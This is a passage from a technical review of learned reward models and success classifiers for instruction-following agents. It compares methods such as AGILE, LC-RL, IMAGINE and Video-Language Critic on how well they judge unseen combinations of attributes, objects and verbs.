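The results were more mixed in the task with L-like and other shapes, where Bahdanau and colleagues used no programmed check. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model, chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its model, and checked 200 final states by eye. The agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks and in 24% of those with eight, where the instruction named a colour and four blocks of another colour were obstacles. Bahdanau and colleagues attribute the failures to the policy, which tended to make progress towards the right shape but then get stuck among the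 other blocks. The success rates alone cannot rule out that the reward model was also less accurate in these crowded scenes.

### What the held-out instructions tested

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that AGILE had learned "a general interpretation" of the language because the policy succeeded on the withheld tenth of the instructions. A random split is a weak test of this claim. The policy's success also does not show that the reward model generalizes, because the reward model had been applied only to training instructions. A lookup classifier that rejected every state under an unfamiliar instruction could have trained the same policy, with the same test score.

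Researchers could have tested the reward model directly in GridLU by freezing it and comparing its judgments on the withheld instructions with the programmed reward. They could also have trained a policy on those instructions with the frozen model as its only source of reward. Later researchers did score reward models directly on held-out goals.

The network's design also matters here. By default, AGILE did not receive an instruction as a sentence. It received a formal expression that had already been divided into its parts, such as

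NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))

For each instruction, a program assembled a network that followed this structure, using twelve modules: three for colours, three for shapes, five for spatial relations and one for the agent. To find a red circle, the network passes the image through the circle module and the result through the red module. The same red module is used for squares, so a new pairing of colour and shape combines modules that have already been trained. The network can still get a new pairing wrong, because the red module has to work with the output of whichever shape module comes before it. But the design builds in much of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, which is that a part should contribute roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. The designers supplied that structure, so the network did not have to learn it from examples.

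Bahdanau and colleagues also tried a structure-agnostic network, which reads the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols. The policy succeeded 97.5% of the time, two points lower than with the default network, so AGILE can learn without the parse. However, the 97.5% was measured on training instructions, and the test on withheld instructions used the default network, so this result is not evidence about generalization.

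### Knowing what to achieve and knowing how

The case for learning a separate reward rests on the hypothesis, stated explicitly by Bahdanau and colleagues, that knowledge of what an instruction asks for should generalize better than knowledge of how to carry it out. The title of their 2018 workshop paper, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*, refers to this distinction. The hypothesis is plausible for a command such as "go to the fruit bowl", because the route to the bowl varies from house to house much more than the bowl's appearance does.

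The evidence is the experiment with immovable red squares, in which further training with the frozen reward model raised the policy's success rate from 52% to 69.3%. The rate had been 98% before the red squares were made immovable. The task remained possible in almost all cases, so the remaining gap must come mostly from the policy, the reward model or both. Fine-tuning a second policy on the programmed reward would help to show how much each contributes.

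The experiment changed the world's dynamics but used only familiar words and attribute-object combinations. An immovable red square looks exactly like a movable one, so the reward model had the same task as before, on much the same images, while the policy had to find new ways of reaching the goal. This supports the hypothesis for changes that affect only how a goal is reached. An unseen combination such as a red ball changes the goal itself, and may be as hard for the reward model as for the policy.

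### Which failures teach both words

To judge an unseen pairing, a reward model must first have learned that both words matter. The loss makes it possible to calculate how strongly the training data push it to do so. Take a familiar instruction, "find the blue ball", and a model that recognizes balls perfectly but ignores colour. It has to give all balls the same probability. If a share *w* of the negatives show a ball of the wrong colour, and no successes remain among the negatives, its best choice is 1/(1 + *w*), and its loss is

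log(1 + *w*) + *w* log((1 + *w*)/*w*)

A model that used both words could bring the loss to zero. One that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 1.39.

| Wrong-colour balls among the negatives | Probability given to every ball | Loss from ignoring colour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.63 |

With no wrong-colour balls among the failures, the model gains nothing by learning colour, because a shape detector already rejects the other failures, empty floor and blue boxes. The model needs red balls as hard negatives to learn colour and blue boxes to learn shape. Even with the strong incentive in the last row, the reward is not correct until the model has learned colour, because until then it still gives wrong-colour balls a probability well above 0.5.

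An agent that trains on its own mistakes supplies these cases unevenly. In GridLU's simplest episodes, only a quarter of the random distractors share the target's shape and only a quarter share its colour. For a state to count as a near miss, the agent must also end up in the right position next to one of these distractors, which rarely happens with an untrained policy. If the reward model starts to accept balls of any colour, the policy learns to reach them, and its visits to the wrong ones enter the buffer as negatives. The training loop therefore tends to produce counterexamples to the model's current errors, which a fixed set of failures cannot do.

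The discarding rule works against this because it removes the highest-scoring states, and a colour-blind model scores a red ball as high as a blue one. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that setting the anticipated negative rate too low may deprive the model of its most informative negatives. These negatives also become rarer as the policy improves, because a policy that goes straight to the blue ball produces fewer states next to a red one, and the buffer drops its oldest entries. In GridLU, the training data evidently included enough of them. With a colour-blind reward, the policy would have gone to the wrong block in a noticeable share of episodes and could not have reached 99.5%. It is less certain that there would be enough in a 3D room with many objects, some of them far from the agent's usual path.

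Training produces no such failures for a held-out pairing. The agent never receives the instruction "find the red ball", so it never stops at a blue ball by mistake while trying to follow it. The model has to apply what it learned about "red" from red boxes and red keys. A designer can ensure that training covers those cases well by pairing images of successes with instructions they do not fulfil, as later work on large models does, instead of waiting for the agent to make the relevant mistakes.

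Each instruction also has to appear among both the successes and the failures used to train the reward model. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, trained agents on Room-2-Room, a set of routes through realistic 3D models of buildings, with human-written instructions that average 29 words. To obtain more data, they had another network write instructions for routes that the agent had taken, and added these pairs to the successes. The policy's success rate fell slightly, from 44.9% to 42.7%. The reward model had seen the generated instructions only among the successes, so it gave them a high reward whatever the agent did. Once generated instructions appeared among the failures too, the policy's success rate rose to 50.4%. The opposite problem occurs when a red ball appears only as a distractor, because a model can then learn to reject the object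 whatever the instruction.

### Inferring the reward from demonstrations

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, obtained an instruction reward by another route, inverse reinforcement learning. This method starts from an expert's demonstrations and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. In the version they used, a sequence of actions τ with total reward r(τ) has a probability proportional to e^r(τ), so that better sequences are more likely but none is certain. Making the demonstrations as probable as possible leads to a simple rule for each situation and action:

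change in reward ∝ expert's visits − visits of the best policy under the current reward

Suppose the command is "go to the bed", and the current reward values the bed and the sofa equally. The best policy under that reward goes to each half the time, whereas the expert always goes to the bed. The rule raises the reward at the bed by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.5 and lowers it at the sofa by the same amount. The sofa is a hard negative, and the method finds it without an agent having to walk there. When the policy matches the expert, the difference between them is zero and the reward stops changing, which avoids AGILE's problem of labeling successes "no".

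However, every update requires the best policy under the current reward. Fu and colleagues computed this policy exactly by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of each possible outcome. This requires knowing the environment's dynamics, meaning where every action leads from every position. They called their overall method language-conditioned reward learning, or LC-RL.

The experiments used simulated houses and commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". The dataset had 1,413 tasks, 14 objects and 76 house layouts. Training used 1,004 tasks, and 236 tested new combinations of objects and locations in the same houses. The other 173 took place in new houses. The reward model received four views around the agent in which every pixel was labeled with its object class, so it did not have to recognize a cup from its appearance. The table gives success rates in percent,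 with the new pick-and-place tasks ("move X to Y") also listed separately.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | Of these, pick-and-place | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly learned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| GAIL with exact planning | 66.9 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 56.7 | 36.4 |
| Reward model trained on the true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

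These are success rates of policies, but for LC-RL they reflect the quality of the reward model more directly than such rates usually do. Fu and colleagues again used dynamic programming to find the best policy for the learned reward in each test house. This planning is exact, so if the agent ends in the wrong place, the reward was wrong. The success rate is still a coarse measure of the reward, because it depends mainly on where the reward is highest and does not count errors elsewhere.

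The pick-and-place column is the most relevant to unseen combinations, because "move the cup to the bathroom" names two things and "go to the cup" names only one. LC-RL's success rate on these tasks was 63.8% in training and 56.7% on new combinations. The directly learned policy's rate fell from 20.7% to 10.1%. The reward model in the last row was trained on the correct reward for every state, which is impractical outside a simulator. Its success rate fell less, from 87.0% to 82.5%. This suggests that much of LC-RL's shortfall on new combinations came from an imperfect reward that already limited success in training, and a smaller part came from the new pairings.

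The choice of architecture made little difference to that loss. Fu and colleagues report results for seven ways of processing the image and combining it with the command. Training success ranged from 48% to 67%, and each version's success rate on new tasks was between 71% and 74% of its training rate.

A common error was to reward the agent for reaching the destination of a "move X to Y" command without putting the object down. The reward model had learned part of the instruction and rewarded states that fulfilled only that part, just as a model that ignores colour would reward finding a ball of any colour. Fu and colleagues link this error to lower scores on pick-and-place commands than on "go to" commands. Pick-and-place scores were lower in training and in new houses, but on the new combinations LC-RL scored higher on pick-and-place (56.7%) than on "go to" commands (47.8%).

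### How much the result depends on known dynamics

The gap between LC-RL (51.9%) and the directly learned policy (19.6%) overstates the support for the hypothesis that the "what" generalizes better, because the two methods were tested under different conditions. LC-RL's planner had a complete map of each test house, including new ones, while the directly learned policy had to act from what it saw. The policy also did poorly on its own training tasks, so its low test scores are not only due to a failure to generalize.

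Fu and colleagues reran the test without the map, using DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. With LC-RL's reward, the success rate was 7.7% on new tasks and 8.0% in new houses, no better than the directly learned policy. Much of the failure was due to poor exploration, since the agent almost never reached a goal by chance. Even the reward model trained on the true reward produced only 8.3% on new tasks. When they added hints that pointed towards the goal, which again required the map, that model reached 58.9% and LC-RL only 14.1%. LC-RL's reward was noisy, and an agent that has not yet found the goal will follow small random bumps in the reward. These bumps don't mislead an exact planner as long as the reward at the goal is large.

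AGILE's low scores in the houses also reflect the difficulty of exploration. Fu and colleagues trained it with DQN, and it never solved a pick-and-place task. With an exact planner, GAIL, the method AGILE adapts, came close to LC-RL on new tasks but fell behind in new houses. For new combinations in familiar houses, exact planning during training therefore mattered more than the choice between the two ways of learning the reward.

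Zhou and Small compared the same ideas a year later in Room-2-Room, without giving any method a map. A policy that directly imitated the expert succeeded on 44.5% of new instructions in familiar buildings and 30.0% in new ones. Their version of LC-RL, which replaced exact planning with trial and error, reached 35.9% and 21.6%, and their version of AGILE reached 23.1% and 25.3%. They suggest that AGILE did poorly because its yes-or-no reward was sparse. Their own method, which added generated instructions to both sides of the loss and let the network focus on the relevant words, reached 53.0% and 35.7%, so a learned reward could beat direct imitation without known dynamics.

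These rates again measure policies, which the reward model shaped only during training. In a further experiment, Zhou and Small let both the policy and the reward model keep learning in the new buildings, on routes and instructions that their networks had generated. The success rate in those buildings rose from 35.7% to 49.1%.

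## Scoring each object and attribute separately

The methods described so far differ mainly in where a reward model gets its examples of success and failure. The model's design also affects generalization, because a network that scores objects and attributes separately has less opportunity to memorize whole combinations.

### When evidence adds up

Suppose a success classifier gives an object one point if its colour matches the instruction and subtracts one if it does not. It does the same for shape, and accepts any total above 1. For "find the red ball", a red ball gets 2 points, a blue ball or a red box gets 0, and a blue box gets −2. The classifier can learn the points for red from red boxes and red keys, and the points for balls from blue and green balls. It then accepts only red balls, even if it saw none in training.

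Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, show that a whole class of learning systems can only handle unseen combinations by adding up values in this way. These systems are kernel models, which compare a new input with every training example and add up the examples' learned weights, each multiplied by the example's similarity to the input. Under certain conditions, they closely approximate neural networks. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components, such as colour and shape, they have in common. The output for a training pair is then a sum of three values:

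f(red, box) = f₁(red) + f₂(box) + f₁₂(red, box)

The last term is a memory of the pair itself, and it allows the model to fit any training data. No training example shares both colour and shape with an unseen red ball, so only two terms remain:

f(red, ball) = f₁(red) + f₂(ball)

If the input has more components, the model also adds a value for every partial combination that occurred in training. This matters for reward models because a match between a word and an attribute is a combination of two components. In our example, the four components are the colour word, the shape word, the object's colour and the object's shape. Training paired the word "red" with a red object whenever the agent found a red box, and the word "ball" with a ball whenever it found a blue ball. Both matches can therefore contribute to the score of the red ball, and the task has the additive form.

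Some tasks do not have this form. Take the instruction "put two objects of the same colour together", and suppose that the model has seen red and blue objects only in pairs with other colours. Adding one value for each object gives

f(red, red) + f(blue, blue) = f(red, blue) + f(blue, red)

because both sides contain the same four values. The two same-colour pairs cannot both score above a threshold while the two mixed pairs score below it. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a related task, in which a model must infer from A = B and B = C that A = C, and found that kernel models cannot generalize on it. The same models can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because a ranking needs only one value for each item.

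### How networks fail on additive tasks

A model can still fail on a task that has the additive form. Standard training favours solutions with small weights, which spread the answer over all the available terms. Part of the answer for each training pair therefore ends up in the memory of that pair, and is missing when a new pair arrives. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. For a family of tasks in which the model must add two hidden numbers, they prove that its answers for new pairs are too small by the factor

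m = *p*S / (1 + (*p* − 2)S)

Here, S is the share of the model's internal representation that encodes each component alone, and the remaining 1 − 2S encodes the pair. *p* is the number of values that appear in every possible combination during training.

The formula applies to addition, not to matching words with objects, but the point system can illustrate what a leak of this size could do. If S is 0.3 and *p* is 1, the factor is 0.43. The red ball's score falls from 2 points to 0.86, and the classifier rejects it. If *p* is 2, the factor is 0.6 and the score is 1.2, which is enough for the classifier to accept it. A model with no representation of pairs (S = 0.5) has no leak. At the other extreme, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that an untrained network of a common type (ReLU) encodes only whole combinations in the limit of infinite depth. A model that learns from such a representation is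 in effect a lookup classifier.

Biased training data can cause a different failure, *shortcut bias*. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context cue determines which of two features decides the answer, much as an instruction might tell an agent to sort by colour or by shape. When they withheld a quarter of the feature combinations, the cue alone predicted the answer in two-thirds of the training examples. Kernel models got either all of the new combinations right or all of them wrong, depending on their internal representations. The models that failed had relied on the cue and memorized the exceptions. When Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld fewer combinations, the cue became less predictive and a much wider range of models succeeded.

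The same problems appeared in three standard types of image network trained on combinations of handwritten digits or small photographs. The networks' sums for new pairs were too small, and the error generally shrank as training covered more combinations. On the most biased version of the context task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their size, and none of the networks was a reward model.

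### One scorer for every object

A designer can make the task easier by dividing the input into objects in advance. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) did this in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* for IMAGINE, an agent that sets its own goals and learns its own reward. IMAGINE acts in Playground, a simulated two-dimensional world in which each scene contains three objects. The objects come in 32 types, including animals, plants and furniture, and in three colours. The agent can move, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies.

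At the end of each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, such as "grasp blue cat". The reward model trains on the final state, with these descriptions labeled as successes and all the other goals the agent knows labeled as failures. If the agent is holding a blue cat, the state is therefore labeled a failure for "grasp red cat". This gives the model hard negatives that AGILE obtained only when its policy made the relevant mistake. The labels also stay correct as the policy improves, provided the descriptions are complete.

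The reward model judges a state *s* for a goal *g* in four steps:

1. A language network converts the goal into a list of 100 numbers.
2. A small network converts this list into an attention vector α, which contains a weight between 0 and 1 for every feature of an object.
3. The model multiplies the features *s*ᵢ of each object by these weights, and a scorer that is the same for all objects converts the result into a probability.
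4. A logical OR gives a reward of 1 if the probability for any object exceeds 0.5.

In a formula, with ⊙ for multiplication feature by feature:

R(*s*, *g*) = OR over all objects *i* of [scorer(*s*ᵢ ⊙ α(*g*)) > 0.5]

The features include the object's type, colour, size and position, whether the agent is holding it, and the agent's position. They also include the change in each of these since the start of the episode, so the scorer can detect growth.

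The scorer does not receive the goal itself, so the goal can affect the result only through the features that the attention vector lets through. When Colas and colleagues inspected the trained weights, they found that the vector suppresses the type named in the goal and passes all the others. Any type signal that reaches the scorer then means that the object is of the wrong type. To trace a scene by hand, we can assume that colour works the same way and that the scorer computes

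score = held − wrong type − wrong colour

where each term is 0 or 1 and a score above 0.5 counts as success. The goal is "grasp red tree", and the scene contains a red tree, a blue tree and a red dog.

| Object | Wrong type | Wrong colour | Score if held | Score if not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red tree | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| blue tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| red dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only holding the red tree earns a reward. If the agent holds the blue tree, the scores are 0, 0 and −1, and the OR returns 0. A model that pooled the features of all three objects could wrongly give a reward here, because the scene contains something red, a tree and something held. Scoring each object separately ensures that the agent earns a reward only when a single object has all three properties.

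In this design, the scorer receives the colour and type attributes together, so it can still memorize colour-type pairs.

The OR also accumulates errors, because each additional object is another chance for the scorer to make a mistake. If the scorer wrongly accepts 2% of objects, and its errors are independent, the model will wrongly accept 6% of scenes with three objects and 18% of scenes with ten. *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper about this architecture, points out that an OR works equally well for any number of objects, which is true of the OR itself but not of the model as a whole.

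### Five kinds of new goal

Playground has 256 achievable goals. Colas and colleagues withheld 64 of them, which they divided into five types of generalization.

| Type | Example | What is new | Test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attribute-object | grasp red tree | "red" with "tree" | 4 |
| 2. Object identification | grasp red flower | the word "flower" | 8 |
| 3. Predicate-category | grasp any animal | "grasp" with "animal" | 4 |
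| 4. Predicate-object | grasp any fly | "grasp" with "fly" | 4 |
| 5. Predicate dynamics | grow any plant | "grow" with plants | 44 |

The split withholds certain sentences from training but keeps the objects they describe. If the agent grasps a red tree during training, the program can still describe this as "grasp any tree" or "grasp red plant", but not as "grasp red tree". Red trees can appear in both successes and failures, and only the phrase is new, as with gSCAN's yellow squares.

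The test goals include the unknown word "flower", and 49 of the 64 begin with "grow", compared with only about a quarter of the training goals. The split therefore has some atom divergence, although Colas and colleagues describe it as having none. Because "grow" is so common in the test set, an average over that set mainly measures whether a model can apply "grow" to plants, and is weak evidence of how it handles new pairings of colour and object.

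### How well the reward model judged new goals

Colas and colleagues tested the reward model separately from the policy, on 50,000 recorded episodes. They compared the modular network described above with a flat network, which processes the features of the whole scene at once. The table gives the average F1 score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Reward model | Training goals | Held-out goals |
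|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Flat | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.22 (0.05) |

Separate scoring helped, but the flat network did poorly even on goals it had seen in training, so much of the modular network's advantage was in learning the task at all. The modular network also kept more of its training score on held-out goals, 65% compared with 37% for the flat network.

The unknown word "flower" explains only part of the modular network's drop from 0.98 to 0.64. Even if the network scored zero on all eight "flower" goals, its average on the other 56 would be 0.73. The attribute-object type, which is closest to the red ball, has so few goals that raising its score from 0 to 1 would change the overall average by at most 0.06.

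Karch and colleagues provide better evidence on this type. They trained a version of the reward model only on goals with "grasp", and gave the scorer two objects at a time so that it could judge goals such as "grasp any right_of dog thing". On held-out goals that named one object, its F1 score was 0.94. Three of these 11 goals were new pairings of colour and object (blue door, green dog and red tree). If 0.94 is a plain average over the goals, these three averaged at least 0.78, even if the other eight were perfect. On held-out goals that related two objects, the F1 score was 0.97, higher than the 0.92 on training goals, but there were only two such held-out goals.

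In all these experiments, the reward model received hand-coded features instead of images. Thirty-two binary values gave each object's type, and three numbers gave its colour. This is close to the ideal case in the kernel theory, in which every component has its own place in the input. The results therefore show how well the model combined attributes that it did not have to recognize. Karch and colleagues suggested adding a network that learns to find objects in images, but did not test this.

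### Comparing the reward model with the policy

Both papers also tested the reward model while it was training together with a policy that scored objects separately in a similar way. Colas and colleagues call the reward model's zero-shot generalization good on all five types except the unknown word, and the policy's excellent on types 1, 3 and 4. Karch and colleagues report that the reward model seemed to generalize less well than the policy, especially on types 1 and 4. Taken at face value, this result contradicts AGILE's hypothesis that the "what" generalizes better than the "how".

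However, the papers report a success rate for the policy and an F1 score for the reward model, and the F1 score is the harder test. Suppose both ignore colour and the goal is "grasp red tree". The policy's test scene contains a red tree and two random objects. With 32 object types, there is only about a 4% chance that either random object is a tree of a different colour, and even then the policy would choose correctly half the time. It would therefore succeed in about 98% of episodes. The reward model has to classify states from many episodes, in which the agent may be holding trees of any colour. If the three colours are equally common, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 33%, which gives an F1 score of 0.5.

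Neither paper shows that its networks ignored colour, but this example shows that the two scores are not comparable. Both papers also warn that the test states came from a different policy, so the F1 scores may not reflect how well the reward model generalized during joint training. A fair comparison would put a blue tree next to the red one in the policy's scenes, and test the reward model on the states the policy ends up in.

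### Training the policy on imagined goals

A reward model that can judge new goals can help the policy learn them, whichever of the two generalizes better at first. IMAGINE does this by inventing goals. If two known sentences differ in only one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", the agent treats the two words as interchangeable. It can then construct "grow green tree" from "grasp green tree". The method produced 136 sentences outside the training set, including 56 of the 64 test goals. Others were ungrammatical ("grow blue red thing") or impossible ("grow red lamp").

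The policy practised these goals with rewards from the learned model, which had received no labels for them. Colas and colleagues report that the policy's average success rate on held-out goals was 0.76 with imagined goals and 0.51 without them. This measures behaviour, but it is also indirect evidence about the reward model, which was the only source of feedback on the new goals. In a control experiment, adding random sentences did not significantly improve success. A policy with a flat architecture did not benefit from imagined goals, with success rates of 0.15 and 0.17.

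The task of growing plants shows how the reward can correct the policy. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only when it brings water. The agent had learned "grow" from animals, so it initially brought plants food and water equally often. The learned reward depended on whether the plant had grown, so only water earned a positive reward. The policy gradually began bringing water more often. This case does support AGILE's hypothesis, because the meaning of "grow" transferred to plants even though the method of achieving it had to change.

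It may also account for most of the improvement. If the entire gain came from the 44 goals about growing plants, their average success rate rose by 36 percentage points. The policy already did well on new pairings of colour and object, so the gain is weak evidence about how the reward model scored those pairings.

### Composing detectors by logic

IMAGINE's scorer still has to learn how to combine colour and type. A designer can instead fix the combination in advance and learn only the atoms. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train a network to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each atom, such as "is the agent at a red object?" and "is the agent at a triangle?" A formal task description then combines the answers. The condition for reaching a red triangle is

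red AND triangle

The descriptions are reward machines, which specify the conditions that earn a reward and the order in which the agent must meet them. Once the network has learned the atoms, a new task requires no further labels.

One of Li and colleagues' test worlds was GeoGrid, an eight-by-eight grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. The network learned the five atoms from 5,000 recordings of random behaviour. They compared this method with an end-to-end reward model, which learned from the same recordings to predict the rewards for each test task directly. They trained policies on each method's rewards and scored the policies with the simulator's true labels.

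| Task | Composed reward | End-to-end reward | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| The same sequence, repeatedly | 5.36 | 0 | 5.36 |
| All six objects, in order of colour | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| One object of each colour in order, no triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | 1 |

These scores measure the policies, but Li and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones during training. In GeoGrid, the composed reward matched the true reward almost perfectly, while the end-to-end model gave almost no reward for three of the four tasks, probably because successes were rare in the recordings. In a simulated robot world with drawers and boxes, the end-to-end model instead gave large rewards to policies that achieved almost nothing.

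The experiments tested new tasks but no new pairings of colour and shape. Every GeoGrid scene contained all six objects, so the "red" detector could learn from both red triangles and red circles. The logic guarantees that the reward requires both "red" and "triangle", but the "red" detector, like AGILE's modules, may still fail on a shape that never appeared in red during training.

In the robot world, correct rewards were too rare for the agent to find by chance, so Li and colleagues added hints based on how close it was to satisfying each atom. For a conjunction, they used the smaller of the two estimates. This can overestimate how close the agent is to satisfying both atoms with the same object. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but the red triangle may be far away. The hints were still essential, because policies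 trained without them scored zero on all three robot tasks.

The reward itself also depends on how errors in the atoms combine. Suppose that the detectors for "red" and "ball" are each right 95% of the time, on both positive and negative cases, and that their errors are independent. Both are right with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The effect on the reward depends on the object:

| Object | Calculation | Chance of acceptance as a red ball |
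|---|---|---|
| red ball | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% |
| blue ball or red box | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% |
| blue box | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% |

With a third atom, such as "large", the model would accept only 86% of true successes. If the agent visits the nine objects from the first section equally often, the two-atom model has a recall of 90% and a precision of 82%. About 95% of its false positives are hard negatives.

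The detectors' errors may not be independent. If poor lighting causes both detectors to fail on the same images, the model could accept up to 95% of red balls, but also up to 5% of blue boxes. An unseen pairing may also make one detector less reliable. If the "red" detector has learned only from boxes and keys and recognizes 70% of red balls as red, the composed model will accept about 67% of them, even though it combines the detectors' outputs correctly.

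## Judging verbs on new objects

A new pairing of verb and object is harder to judge than a new pairing of colour and shape. Verbs such as "open" and "lift" describe a change, which a single image may not show. One image is enough to show that a ball is red, but it may not be enough to show that an agent has opened a drawer, because the drawer may have been open all along. The same verb can also involve quite different movements on different objects.

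### What the final image leaves out

We can compare a success classifier that receives only the last image of an episode with one that receives the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of observations from start to finish, assuming that each makes the best possible use of its input.

| Instruction | Start | What the agent does | End | Final-image classifier | Trajectory classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
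| open the drawer | closed | pulls it open | open | yes | yes |
| open the drawer | open | nothing | open | yes | no |
| lift the vase | on the table | raises it | in the air | yes | yes |
| lift the vase | on the table | raises it and puts it back | on the table | no | yes, if raising it once counts |

In the second row, the final-image classifier rewards the agent for doing nothing. Starting every episode with the drawer closed would prevent this, and so would adding the first image to the classifier's input. Neither change helps in the fourth row, where the last image is the same as if the agent had never touched the vase. The reward model in Playground received roughly the information in the first and last images, which is how it could detect growing plants.

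### One verb, several movements

A trajectory shows how an object changed, but the classifier still has to recognize the change as an instance of the verb. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, several of which share a verb. As *Spatial Policy* (2025) describes, the arm opens a door by pulling its handle, and opens a faucet by moving to the right of the handle and turning it left. The programmed checks also differ between objects. In the conditions that *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) lists, a lever counts as pulled when it is within 7.5 degrees of a target angle, and a coffee cup when it is within a certain distance of a target point.

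In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, a model can judge a new pair only from what it shares with the training examples. A red ball shares its colour with a red box, but a faucet turned to the left has no such visible property in common with an opened drawer, although both instructions use the word "open". If this holds here, the model needs an internal feature that applies to both objects, such as "the handle has moved away from its closed position", and training on drawers alone is unlikely to produce one.

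### A truth function for whole episodes

In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) tested new verb-object pairs in a setting where the verb looks the same on every object. They trained a success classifier, which they call a truth function. This network reads a description and a complete episode and outputs the probability that the description is true. They did not train a policy with it, so all their scores measure the classifier itself.

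The Temporal Playground environment extends Playground to episodes of 30 steps and has three verbs. "Grasp" is visible at a single moment, "grow" depends on how an object's size changes, and "shake" on how its position changes. The word "was" puts a description in the past, so "was grasp red chameleon" is true if the agent has grasped the red chameleon and let it go. A scripted bot produced 56,837 episodes, and a grammar supplied 2,672 descriptions. Only one in ten training examples was true, and some of the larger networks learned to output "false" every time.

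Karch and colleagues mainly compared three versions of the Transformer, a network in which the parts of the input exchange information directly. The unstructured version processes all objects, moments and words together. The temporal-first version condenses each object's history into a summary and then combines the summaries. The spatial-first version condenses the whole scene at each moment and then combines the moments. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step.

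On a random 15% of sentences withheld from training, the unstructured and temporal-first networks reached an average F1 score of 1.0 for simple grasping sentences and 0.96 for sentences with "grow", "shake" or the past tense. On the hardest category, which also located objects relative to one another, they scored 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the LSTMs and 0.75 for the spatial-first networks. Karch and colleagues suggest that the spatial-first design loses track of which object is which. To judge "grow red cat", a network has to follow the size of one particular cat, which is difficult if it has already merged the cat with everything else in the scene.

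For a stricter test, they removed every sentence that combined "grow" with a plant, along with three colour-object pairs (red cat, blue door and green cactus). They report that the unstructured and temporal-first networks did well on both tests, while the spatial-first networks and LSTMs did poorly. Scores fell by less than 5% on hard negatives, false examples that shared either the object or the action with the description.

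This is good evidence that a learned judge can apply a known verb to a new kind of object, but the conditions were favourable. Growth increases the same number in the input whether the object is a cat or a cactus, and the network received that number directly rather than an image. The split also removed sentences rather than episodes. The grammar allows the description "grow thing", which names no plant, so the network could still have learned to recognise plant growth during training, even though the test phrase was new.

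The past tense was much harder. When Karch and colleagues withheld "was grasp", the Transformers' F1 scores fell almost to zero, although training included "was" with the other verbs. They suggest that the networks had associated "grasp" directly with the input that marks an object as held, and ignored the "was" in front of it. Such a network relies on the present state even though it has the whole trajectory available, so it wrongly accepts "was grasp cat" while the agent is holding the cat and wrongly rejects it after the agent lets go.

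Condensing the sentence into a single vector before comparing it with the episode raised these scores by 0.45 to 0.71. The same change lowered scores on another withheld phrase, "right of", by 0.14 to 0.20. Results on the spatial and past-tense tests varied widely between training runs, so a design that appears to generalize in one run may not do so in another.

### Video-Language Critic

*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model, VLC, on camera images of a robot arm. VLC receives an instruction and 12 frames from a video, and encodes them with networks taken from CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. A Transformer then reads the encoded frames in order, along with the encoded instruction, and outputs a score S after each frame. A higher score should mean that the robot is closer to completing the task.

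The training objective has two parts. The first is contrastive. Given a batch of N videos and their captions, the model has to match each video to its own caption:

loss for video *i* = −log( e^S(*v*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^S(*v*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) )

A second term of the same form asks it to match each caption to its own video. The other part of the objective penalizes any fall in the score during a successful video:

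penalty = α × Σₜ max(0, S after frame *t* − S after frame *t* + 1)

Alakuijala and colleagues set α to 33. If the scores over four frames are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the score falls once, by 0.1, so the penalty is 3.3.

The contrastive loss provides little incentive to learn verbs. Suppose a batch contains one video from each of 40 tasks, including opening and closing a drawer, and the model recognizes every object but ignores what happens to it. It cannot tell the two drawer videos apart, so its loss on either is log 2, or 0.69. Guessing among all 40 captions would give a loss of log 40, or 3.69. Recognizing the object therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss, and all of it when no other task uses the same object. The second part of the objective doesn't force the model to learn verbs, because a score that rises as the gripper approaches the drawer would satisfy it.

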